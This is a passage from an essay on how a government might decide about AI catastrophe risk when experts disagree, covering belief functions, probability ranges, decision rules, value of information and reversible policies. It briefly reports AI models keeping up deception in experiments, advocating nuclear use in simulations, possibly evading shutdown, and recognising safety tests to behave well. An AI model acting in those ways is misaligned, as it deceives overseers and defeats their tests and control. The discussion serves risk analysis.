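The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, retold by Sentz and Ferson. One doctor thinks a patient has a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Another thinks the chances are 99 percent for concussion and 1 percent for a tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis they share, Dempster's rule discards the others and assigns it 100 percent, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

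This absurd result disappears if the analyst treats each doctor as 99 percent reliable before applying the same rule. Belief in a tumour then falls from 1 to about 0.015, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.49 each. This answers Zadeh's objection to the rule, but it also means that one percentage point of reliability can change the answer almost completely. Nobody can check how reliable forecasters of human extinction have been, though courts and hospitals may be able to do so for their witnesses and doctors.

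Something similar can happen with only two outcomes. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.9 percent, as Yampolskiy has, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If each assigns the remaining probability to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 0.5, with no ignorance. To the minister, this would look like a well-understood 50 percent risk. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.999, and the wide gap at least shows that the two people disagree.

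Pearl's objections concern Belief itself, which he interprets as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim, but people making decisions normally want to know how likely the claim is to be true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses correctly which it is. Peter decides by tossing a fair coin, so Paul has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the filling. But Paul's Belief that he will win is zero, because while the filling is unknown, neither heads nor tails would prove that he wins. If Mary reveals the filling, his Belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay for information that can't improve their decision. A government that did so might likewise pay for AI research that would leave its estimate of the risk unchanged whatever the result.

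Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. He uses a puzzle in which one of three prisoners is guilty, each with a probability of 1/3, and a jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. The probability that the first is guilty could now be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on whom the jailer would have named if the first were guilty. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 1/2, so there is no gap, even though the prisoner knows nothing about how the jailer chooses whom to name. Lohn's explanation of the gap as ignorance is correct for the die, but an adviser shouldn't assume that a narrow gap always means good evidence.

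Conditional forecasts are another problem. Pearl considers two rules, "if A then B" with a certainty of 0.9 and "if not A then B" with a certainty of 0.7. Intuitively, the certainty of B should be between 0.7 and 0.9, but a method then widely used to encode such rules multiplies the two numbers and gives B a Belief of 0.63. The 2026 panel's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent after rapid AI progress and 2 percent after slow progress. If progress could only be rapid or slow, the same method would give catastrophe a Belief of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the lower forecast. Lohn doesn't suggest encoding forecasts this way, but the theory seems poorly suited to some of the most useful forecasts about AI.

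Lohn acknowledges that Pearl often criticizes belief functions, but quotes his remark that they offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In his next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them. His praise therefore supports asking about evidence more than the calculations. The theory has survived such criticism, and *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists applications in reliability, risk analysis, medicine and other fields.

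Lohn acknowledges that the methods of combination can give strange and varied results, which he calls an "important shortcoming" of his proposal. He says that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' opinions about the strength of evidence as they are of experts' probabilities. He also says that belief and plausibility values may be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But they may be more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of a claim. His main aim is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, so he would not reject the proposal just because it was less accurate.

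### What the two questions add without the mathematics

Experts would struggle to put numbers on their ignorance. Someone who sees three sides of a die knows that three are hidden, but nobody knows how many unseen facts bear on the risk from AI. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but they can't answer without knowing how much is necessary. Many respondents might also answer "How certain are you that a catastrophe will occur?" with the probability they have already given. Lohn knew of no study that had tried Belief and Plausibility on AI risk.

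Asking advisers what evidence they have would be useful even if they answered only in words. As with the estimates before the bin Laden raid, a number alone doesn't show how well informed an adviser is. If testers find next month that AI systems can evade shutdown, an adviser who said 1 percent because most feared disasters never happen may need to change that estimate far more than one who said 1 percent after studying how to contain such systems. The minister also has more to gain from research if most advisers have little evidence.

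An expert who answers the question about evidence for catastrophe has to give the minister's staff something to examine. Lohn mentions an experiment in which AI models maintained deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time, and simulations in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. He also explains what these results don't settle, including when a model would begin to deceive and how far people would defer to AI in a real nuclear crisis. Officials could look for evidence on those points, but they could do very little with a bare estimate of 25 percent.

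The question about evidence against catastrophe may be even more useful, because sceptics have to justify their estimates less often. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a justification only from people who want restrictions. Under Lohn's proposal, someone who says 0.1 percent would also have to explain what makes disaster so unlikely. If the sceptics described specific safeguards, the concerned group could say whether they expected them to work. If the sceptics said only that dramatic predictions usually fail, the minister would learn that their low estimate comes from a general rule rather than knowledge of AI.

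These questions would be easy to try. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its panel every month, and it could ask half of the experts for only a probability and ask the other half to describe the evidence on both sides before giving one. Comparing the two groups would show whether describing the evidence changes people's estimates or brings them closer together.

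## Whether a wide range permits any policy

Even after every adviser has described their evidence, the minister may have nothing firmer than a range of 0.1 to 20 percent. According to the permissiveness objection, such a range is worse than useless, because it supports whatever the minister already wanted to do. Set out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For each policy under discussion, the range contains a probability at which that policy is the best choice.
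2. The minister may act on any probability in the range.
3. So the minister can justify any of the policies.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the range is useful has to show that a premise is false. Whether premise 1 is true depends on the policies and can be checked with arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about premise 2, which is a claim about how people should decide.

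### Three policies and one range

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the minister has three options. Keeping current policy costs nothing. A modest safety programme, the policy from the first section, costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk. A halt to advanced AI development costs 50 units and removes nine tenths of the risk. These numbers are illustrative. If p is the probability of catastrophe without any new policy, the expected losses are as follows.

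| Policy | Expected loss | Loss at 0.1 percent | Loss at 20 percent | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000p | 1 | 200 | Below 0.5 percent |
| Modest programme | 1 + 800p | 1.8 | 161 | 0.5 to 7 percent |
| Halt | 50 + 100p | 50.1 | 70 | Above 7 percent |

Premise 1 is true here because the minister's range starts below 0.5 percent and ends above 7 percent, so each option is best at some probability within it.

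How plausible premise 2 is depends partly on where the range came from. If the range is a spread of advisers' estimates, a minister who acts on 0.1 percent is siding with the most sceptical adviser and should give the others a reason. If it is one analyst's interval, the analyst probably finds the middle more believable than the ends. Premise 2 is most plausible for an imprecise probability, where the evidence doesn't favour any number in the range over the others.

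### Rules for choosing without a single probability

Some decision theorists defend rules that come close to premise 2. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, which permits an option if it has the best expected result at at least one probability in the range. Maximality is slightly more permissive, ruling out an option only if a single rival has a better expected result at every probability in the range.

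*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which E-admissibility and maximality disagree. A coin's chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent, and the options include a sure payment of 2.35 and two bets. The first bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and is better than the sure payment if the chance of heads is above 35 percent. The second pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and is better than the sure payment if the chance of heads is below about 41 percent. At every probability in the range, at least one bet is better than the sure payment, so the payment is not E-admissible. But neither bet is better across the whole range, so maximality permits the payment.

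Both rules permit all three of the minister's policies. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) find the same problem in a study of climate policy that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. E-admissibility would probably permit any of them, since each is best on some probabilities that fit the evidence. They object that this gives a single probability too much influence, and compare the range to a committee where one member's support makes a policy acceptable even if everyone else considers it a disaster. Levi himself supplements E-admissibility with further tests that depend on the decision-maker's values.

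Permitting only options that are best at every probability in the range would be no better. Mogensen and Thorstad call this the Conservative rule, and none of the three policies satisfies it. The minister still has to choose, because doing nothing is the same as carrying on.

Other rules usually single out one policy. A cautious minister could choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest, a rule that Troffaes calls Γ-maximin. An optimist could instead choose the option with the lowest expected loss anywhere in the range. A third rule minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between an option's expected loss and that of the best option at the same probability. The minister could also combine the ends of the range into a single probability.

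| Rule | Carry on | Modest programme | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst expected loss | 200 | 161 | 70 | Halt |
| Smallest best expected loss | 1 | 1.8 | 50.1 | Carry on |
| Smallest maximum regret | 130 | 91 | 49.1 | Halt |
| Geometric mean, about 1.4 percent | 14.1 | 12.3 | 51.4 | Modest programme |
| Arithmetic mean, about 10 percent | 100.5 | 81.4 | 60.1 | Halt |

Three of the five rules lead to the halt, but that result depends on the numbers. If the halt cost 120 units instead of 50, its worst expected loss would still be the lowest of the three policies, at 140. But its maximum regret would be 119, compared with 21 for the modest programme, so a minister who minimised regret would choose the programme.

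All three expected losses rise with p, so looking only at the worst case means acting on the highest estimate in the range, and one adviser can decide the policy. If the range ended at 6 percent, the cautious minister would choose the modest programme, which has a worst expected loss of 49, compared with 56 for the halt. One more adviser who said 20 percent would change the choice to the halt, whatever the quality of that adviser's evidence.

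The Hurwicz rule ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best expected losses. In this example, a minister who gives the worst case more than about 35 percent of the weight will choose the halt. One who gives it between 2 and 35 percent will choose the modest programme, and one who gives it less than 2 percent will carry on. Someone who knows which policy they want can easily find a weight that leads to it.

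Rejecting premise 2 is therefore only a partial answer to the objection. The minister can no longer pick any probability, but can still pick a rule, and different rules lead to different policies. A rule is harder than a probability to adjust to fit a preferred policy, because if the minister assumes the worst about AI, officials can ask why the same rule doesn't apply to engineered pandemics or asteroids. As with the funders' choice of pooling method, this works only if the minister states the rule before seeing which policy it leads to, and if someone remembers it when the next decision comes.

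### When the range excludes a policy

Premise 1 is often false. Here are four ranges for the same three policies.

| Range | Highest estimate divided by lowest | Policies that are best somewhere in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 20 percent | 200 | All three |
| 1 to 20 percent | 20 | Modest programme, halt |
| 0.6 to 6 percent | 10 | Modest programme |
| 6.5 to 7.5 percent | 1.15 | Modest programme, halt |

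A minister with a range of 1 to 20 percent can't justify carrying on, because the modest programme is better than carrying on at every probability in that range. With a range of 0.6 to 6 percent, the programme is the only defensible choice, even though the top of the range is ten times the bottom. A narrower range of 6.5 to 7.5 percent leaves the choice between the programme and the halt open. As with the single policy in the first section, a range's position relative to the break-even points matters more than its width.

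Width still affects how much harm a mistake can do. In the narrowest range, the wrong choice between the programme and the halt is at most 3.5 units worse than the right one, so a minister could pick either without much harm. In the widest, the programme can turn out 91 units worse than the halt, and the halt can turn out 49 units worse than carrying on.

The example also treats the costs of the policies as known, which makes the range look more useful than it is. If the halt might cost anything from 25 to 100 units, the probability at which it becomes better than the programme could be anywhere from 3.4 to 14.1 percent. The range of 0.6 to 6 percent would then no longer determine which of the two is better, and an opponent of the halt might find it easier to exaggerate its cost than to dispute the risk.

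### Whether the minister should have a single probability

A more radical reply to the objection is that a rational person should never hold a range of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a pair of bets to argue that a belief should have one exact probability, which is what he means by "sharp".

Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow is the range from 10 to 80 percent. A bookmaker offers a bet against rain, which wins $15 if the day is dry and loses $10 if it rains, and immediately afterwards offers a bet on rain, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows both offers are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

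A person with a single probability will take at least one of these bets, because the bet against rain is attractive below 60 percent and the bet on rain is attractive above 40 percent. The range of 10 to 80 percent extends below 40 and above 60, so permissive rules make each bet optional. Someone with this range may therefore refuse both bets and forgo the guaranteed $5 from taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

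A government could make a similar mistake. It might reject a safety measure because the risk could be as low as 0.1 percent, and a month later reject a plan to speed up useful AI because the risk could be as high as 20 percent. Each refusal could be defended on its own, but rejecting both was foolish if adopting both would have left the country better off at every probability in the range.

Elga considers several ways to defend the use of ranges. One is to bet according to the midpoint, so that someone whose probability of rain is 10 to 80 percent acts on 45 percent and values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. But it is odd for evidence too vague to fix a probability to fix a price to the cent. Another is to say that each refusal of a bet is rational but the sequence of refusals is not. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same consequences from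 the bet on rain whether or not they refused an earlier bet, so the earlier refusal can't affect whether it is rational to refuse this one. This reply is less convincing for governments. Companies and voters have to plan around public policy, so a government has good reason to care whether this month's decision fits with last month's.

The argument also fails against one of the rules above. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that a person who looks ahead and judges options by their worst expected result will take both bets. They know that if they take the bet against rain, they will also want the bet on rain, because it turns a possible loss into a sure gain. If they refuse the first bet, they will refuse the second too and end up with nothing. Sahlin and Weirich defend this rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. Bradley and Steele go further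 in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), arguing that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept even rules that permit refusing both bets as legitimate.

The main argument for ranges comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence" in a passage that Elga quotes. On this view, even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on one number. The evidence on AI catastrophe seems unspecific in this sense.

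Joyce seems more convincing about what the minister should believe, since the evidence may not justify a single number. But Elga seems more convincing about how the minister should act, because a minister who uses different ends of the range for different decisions can do worse than one who arbitrarily chose 2 percent and kept to it.

Even if Elga is right that probabilities should be sharp, that would not answer the objection that a wide range permits any policy. Like de Finetti's view, his conclusion allows people to hold different probabilities on the same evidence, so a minister who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent could let AI development continue while another who put it at 20 percent ordered a halt. Neither minister could switch between numbers, but a prime minister could still get the policy she preferred by appointing the one whose probability supported it.

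People still use the argument to resist the idea that uncertainty makes every choice equally defensible. In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used Elga's paper against an extreme version of the permissiveness objection, the claim that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action over any other. Elga's paper would help against that claim if its argument succeeded, since a person with one probability for each outcome can usually rank their options. But the claim also fails if a range lies entirely on one side of a break-even point, whether or not probabilities should be sharp.

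### What happens when experts give one number

A government that distrusts ranges could ask for single figures instead. Economists tell a story in which an adviser gives President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle and demands a number. Manski (2018) repeats it in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* to illustrate the habit, which he has long criticised, of making exact predictions from assumptions too weak to support them. In 2010, for instance, official forecasters told Congress that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. They gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people and firms would respond to the law.

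*Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) classifies forms of unwarranted certainty in policy analysis. One is "duelling certitudes", where analysts start from different assumptions and publish contradictory predictions without expressing doubt. Another is conflating science with advocacy, where an analyst chooses assumptions because they lead to a desired conclusion.

These categories suggest a good reply to the permissiveness objection. Suppose the sceptics published only their estimate of 0.1 percent and the worried experts only theirs of 20 percent. A minister could still choose the number that suited a favoured policy, and more easily, because neither document would include the other estimate. The minister's freedom comes from the disagreement among experts, which exists whether or not anyone reports it as a range. When one adviser reports both figures together, Parliament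 can at least see which one the minister left out.

Manski accepts a conventional single figure in one setting, financial accounting, where people can't complete a transaction until they agree on an amount. A finance ministry could do the same and tell every department to assume a 2 percent risk of AI catastrophe when it appraises spending. This would prevent departments from choosing whichever estimate suited them. But Manski points out that a society that treats an agreed figure as the truth has no reason to pay for research into whether it is right. The ministry would therefore need to set a review date and publish a range beside the figure.

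Manski doubts that people need false certainty for psychological reasons. Some people find uncertainty intolerable, but he cites estimates that only 3 to 7 percent ever suffer from generalised anxiety disorder, the wider condition that clinicians associate with this intolerance. That evidence is less relevant to politics, where a minister who is comfortable with uncertainty may still want a single number because it is easier to defend in an interview.

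### Policies that do well enough

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a different approach, robust satisficing, which analysts at the RAND Corporation developed for problems where nobody can agree on probabilities. The minister sets a standard for an acceptable result and chooses the policy that meets it over the widest part of the range, rather than the best policy at some probability. RAND analysts usually test policies against a large set of simulated futures, such as the 1,611 combinations of assumptions in the climate study mentioned earlier, but they can also apply the method to a range of probabilities.

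In the three-policy example, the standard could be the largest expected loss that the minister is willing to accept.

| Largest acceptable loss | Carrying on is acceptable up to | Modest programme is acceptable up to | Halt is acceptable up to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.4 percent | 0.375 percent | Never | Carry on |
| 40 units | 4 percent | 4.9 percent | Never | Modest programme |
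| 70 units | 7 percent | 8.6 percent | 20 percent | Halt |

Standards below 5 units lead to carrying on, standards from 5 to 57 lead to the programme, and higher ones lead to the halt, until the standard is so lax that other policies also meet it across the whole range. A minister can therefore again reach any of the three policies by choosing the standard to suit. But voters and legislators can reasonably debate how large an expected loss a country should accept, while they are in a much worse position to debate whether the probability is 0.1 or 20 percent.

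The method is awkward because the "widest part" of a range depends on how one measures width. The problem is clearest for an older rule, Starr's domain criterion, which favours the option that is best over the largest part of the range. Measured in percentage points, the halt is best over 65 percent of the minister's range and the modest programme over 33 percent. Measured in factors of ten, the programme is best over 50 percent and the halt over only 20 percent. Choosing a scale looks much like assigning probabilities to the probabilities, which these methods were meant to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights implied by a scale need not be probabilities if the range doesn't contain one correct but unknown number, though they aren't sure readers will find this persuasive.

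Robust satisficing avoids the difficulty in this example. Each policy is acceptable from the bottom of the range up to some limit, so the policy with the highest limit is acceptable at every probability where any other policy is, regardless of the scale used.

Mogensen and Thorstad also compare the two rules to voting systems. Under the domain criterion, a policy gets a vote from each probability at which it is the best option, so similar policies can split the vote. If officials drafted three slightly different versions of the halt, each best over a third of the range above 7 percent, none would be best over as many percentage points as the modest programme, and the programme would win. Robust satisficing resembles a system in which voters approve every candidate they find acceptable. Drafting more versions of the halt does not affect whether the original is acceptable.

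Robust satisficing works only if the standard for an acceptable result is fixed. RAND analysts usually accept a result if it has little regret, meaning that it is not much worse than the best available option would have produced. Adding an option can therefore change which results are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, particularly for global catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but it would then involve no regret. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that there is little evidence about how well robust satisficing works for long-term policy, because nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results.

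### What would be worth finding out

The minister can often learn more before choosing, and the break-even points show which information is worth getting. Suppose the minister considers 0.1 and 20 percent equally credible. Acting on the average, the minister would order the halt, with an expected loss of about 60 units. If research could reveal which estimate was right, the minister would carry on at 0.1 percent, with an expected loss of 1 unit, and halt at 20 percent, with an expected loss of 70. The average loss would be 35.5 units, so the information would be worth up to 24.6 units, nearly half the cost of the halt.

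| Two equally credible estimates | Choice without more information | Most the minister should pay to learn which is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 percent | Carry on | 0 |
| 0.1 or 1 percent | Modest programme | 0.4 units |
| 5 or 10 percent | Halt | 7 units |
| 10 or 20 percent | Halt | 0 |
| 0.1 or 20 percent | Halt | 24.6 units |

Settling a twofold disagreement between 5 and 10 percent is worth more than 17 times as much as settling a tenfold disagreement between 0.1 and 1 percent. Forecasters who measure progress by the orders of magnitude they remove from the range could therefore work on the wrong disagreement. For this minister, the most useful research would show whether the risk is above or below 7 percent.

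Even inconclusive research can be valuable. A study with an 80 percent chance of pointing to the right estimate, whether 0.1 or 20 percent, would be worth up to 10.2 units. If it pointed to 20 percent, the minister would still halt. If it pointed to 0.1 percent, the average risk would be about 4 percent, and the modest programme would be the better choice.

The value of information also depends on the decision rule. Someone who minimises the largest regret would give up as much as 49.1 units to learn whether the probability was 0.1 or 20 percent. If they looked only at the worst case, they would give up nothing, because the worst case is 20 percent and they would order the halt at that probability anyway.

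New evidence can also make a range wider, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls dilation. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good showed that a person with single probabilities can expect free information to help, or at least not to hurt.

Suppose two advisers both put the risk at 5 percent, and testers are about to announce whether an AI system has passed a safety test. The first adviser thinks that safe systems pass two-thirds of the time and dangerous ones one-third of the time. The second thinks that dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well, and so reverses the two figures. If the system passes, the first adviser's estimate falls to 2.6 percent and the second's rises to 9.5 percent. If it fails, the first's rises to 9.5 percent and the second's falls to 2.6 percent. Either result turns their agreement on 5 percent into a range of 2.6 to 9.5 percent.

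Before the test, the minister would choose the modest programme, with an expected loss of 41 units. A minister who looks at the worst case would switch to the halt after either result. Both advisers can see in advance that the minister will halt whatever the test shows, and that halting has an expected loss of 55 units at the 5 percent they both started from. The minister should then be willing to pay up to 14 units to avoid hearing the result. Elga mentions in the corrections that the worst-case rule has this general defect of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information. It would be better to find out which adviser is right about the test before running it.

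Evidence that everyone interprets in the same way is more helpful, even if it doesn't bring their estimates closer together. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. By Bayes' rule, the minister's range of 0.1 to 20 percent becomes 0.01 to 2.4 percent. The top of the range is now about 240 times the bottom, up from 200 times, but the range no longer includes any probability at which the halt is best. Equally strong evidence of danger would give a range of about 1 to 71 percent, which includes no probability at which carrying on is best. Under the usual method of revising ranges, ordinary evidence would leave the minister's range unchanged only if it started at 0 to 100 percent.

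### The value of steps that can be reversed

A minister who expects to learn more should also care about which options today's decision leaves open. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, whose work Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, proposed scoring a first step by the share of acceptable long-term plans that remain possible after it. If officials have identified five acceptable plans for AI, a permanent ban that leaves one of them possible scores 1/5, and a temporary pause that leaves all five possible scores 1. The measure gives every acceptable plan equal weight, so officials could change the score by listing one plan several times under different names.

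Expected losses give a more exact comparison. Suppose costs and risks are spread evenly over ten years, and the minister will learn after one year whether the risk is 0.1 or 20 percent. The two values again seem equally likely. If the minister can freely change policy at that point, the approximate expected losses are as follows.

| First year | Policy after that | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Halt permanently | 60 units |
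| Carry on | Best policy for the true risk | 42 units |
| Modest programme | Best policy for the true risk | 40 units |
| Halt | Best policy for the true risk | 38 units |

The first-year choice makes a difference of only 4 units, while being able to change course saves about 20. The temporary halt is slightly better, but only if stopping and restarting the industry costs less than about 2 units. Otherwise, the minister should begin with the modest programme.

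Carrying on can be irreversible too, even if it looks like only waiting. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, can't recall them, and a country that has come to depend on AI may find a halt politically impossible. If carrying on for a year ruled out the halt for good, its expected loss would rise from 42 units to 83, making it by far the worst option in the table.
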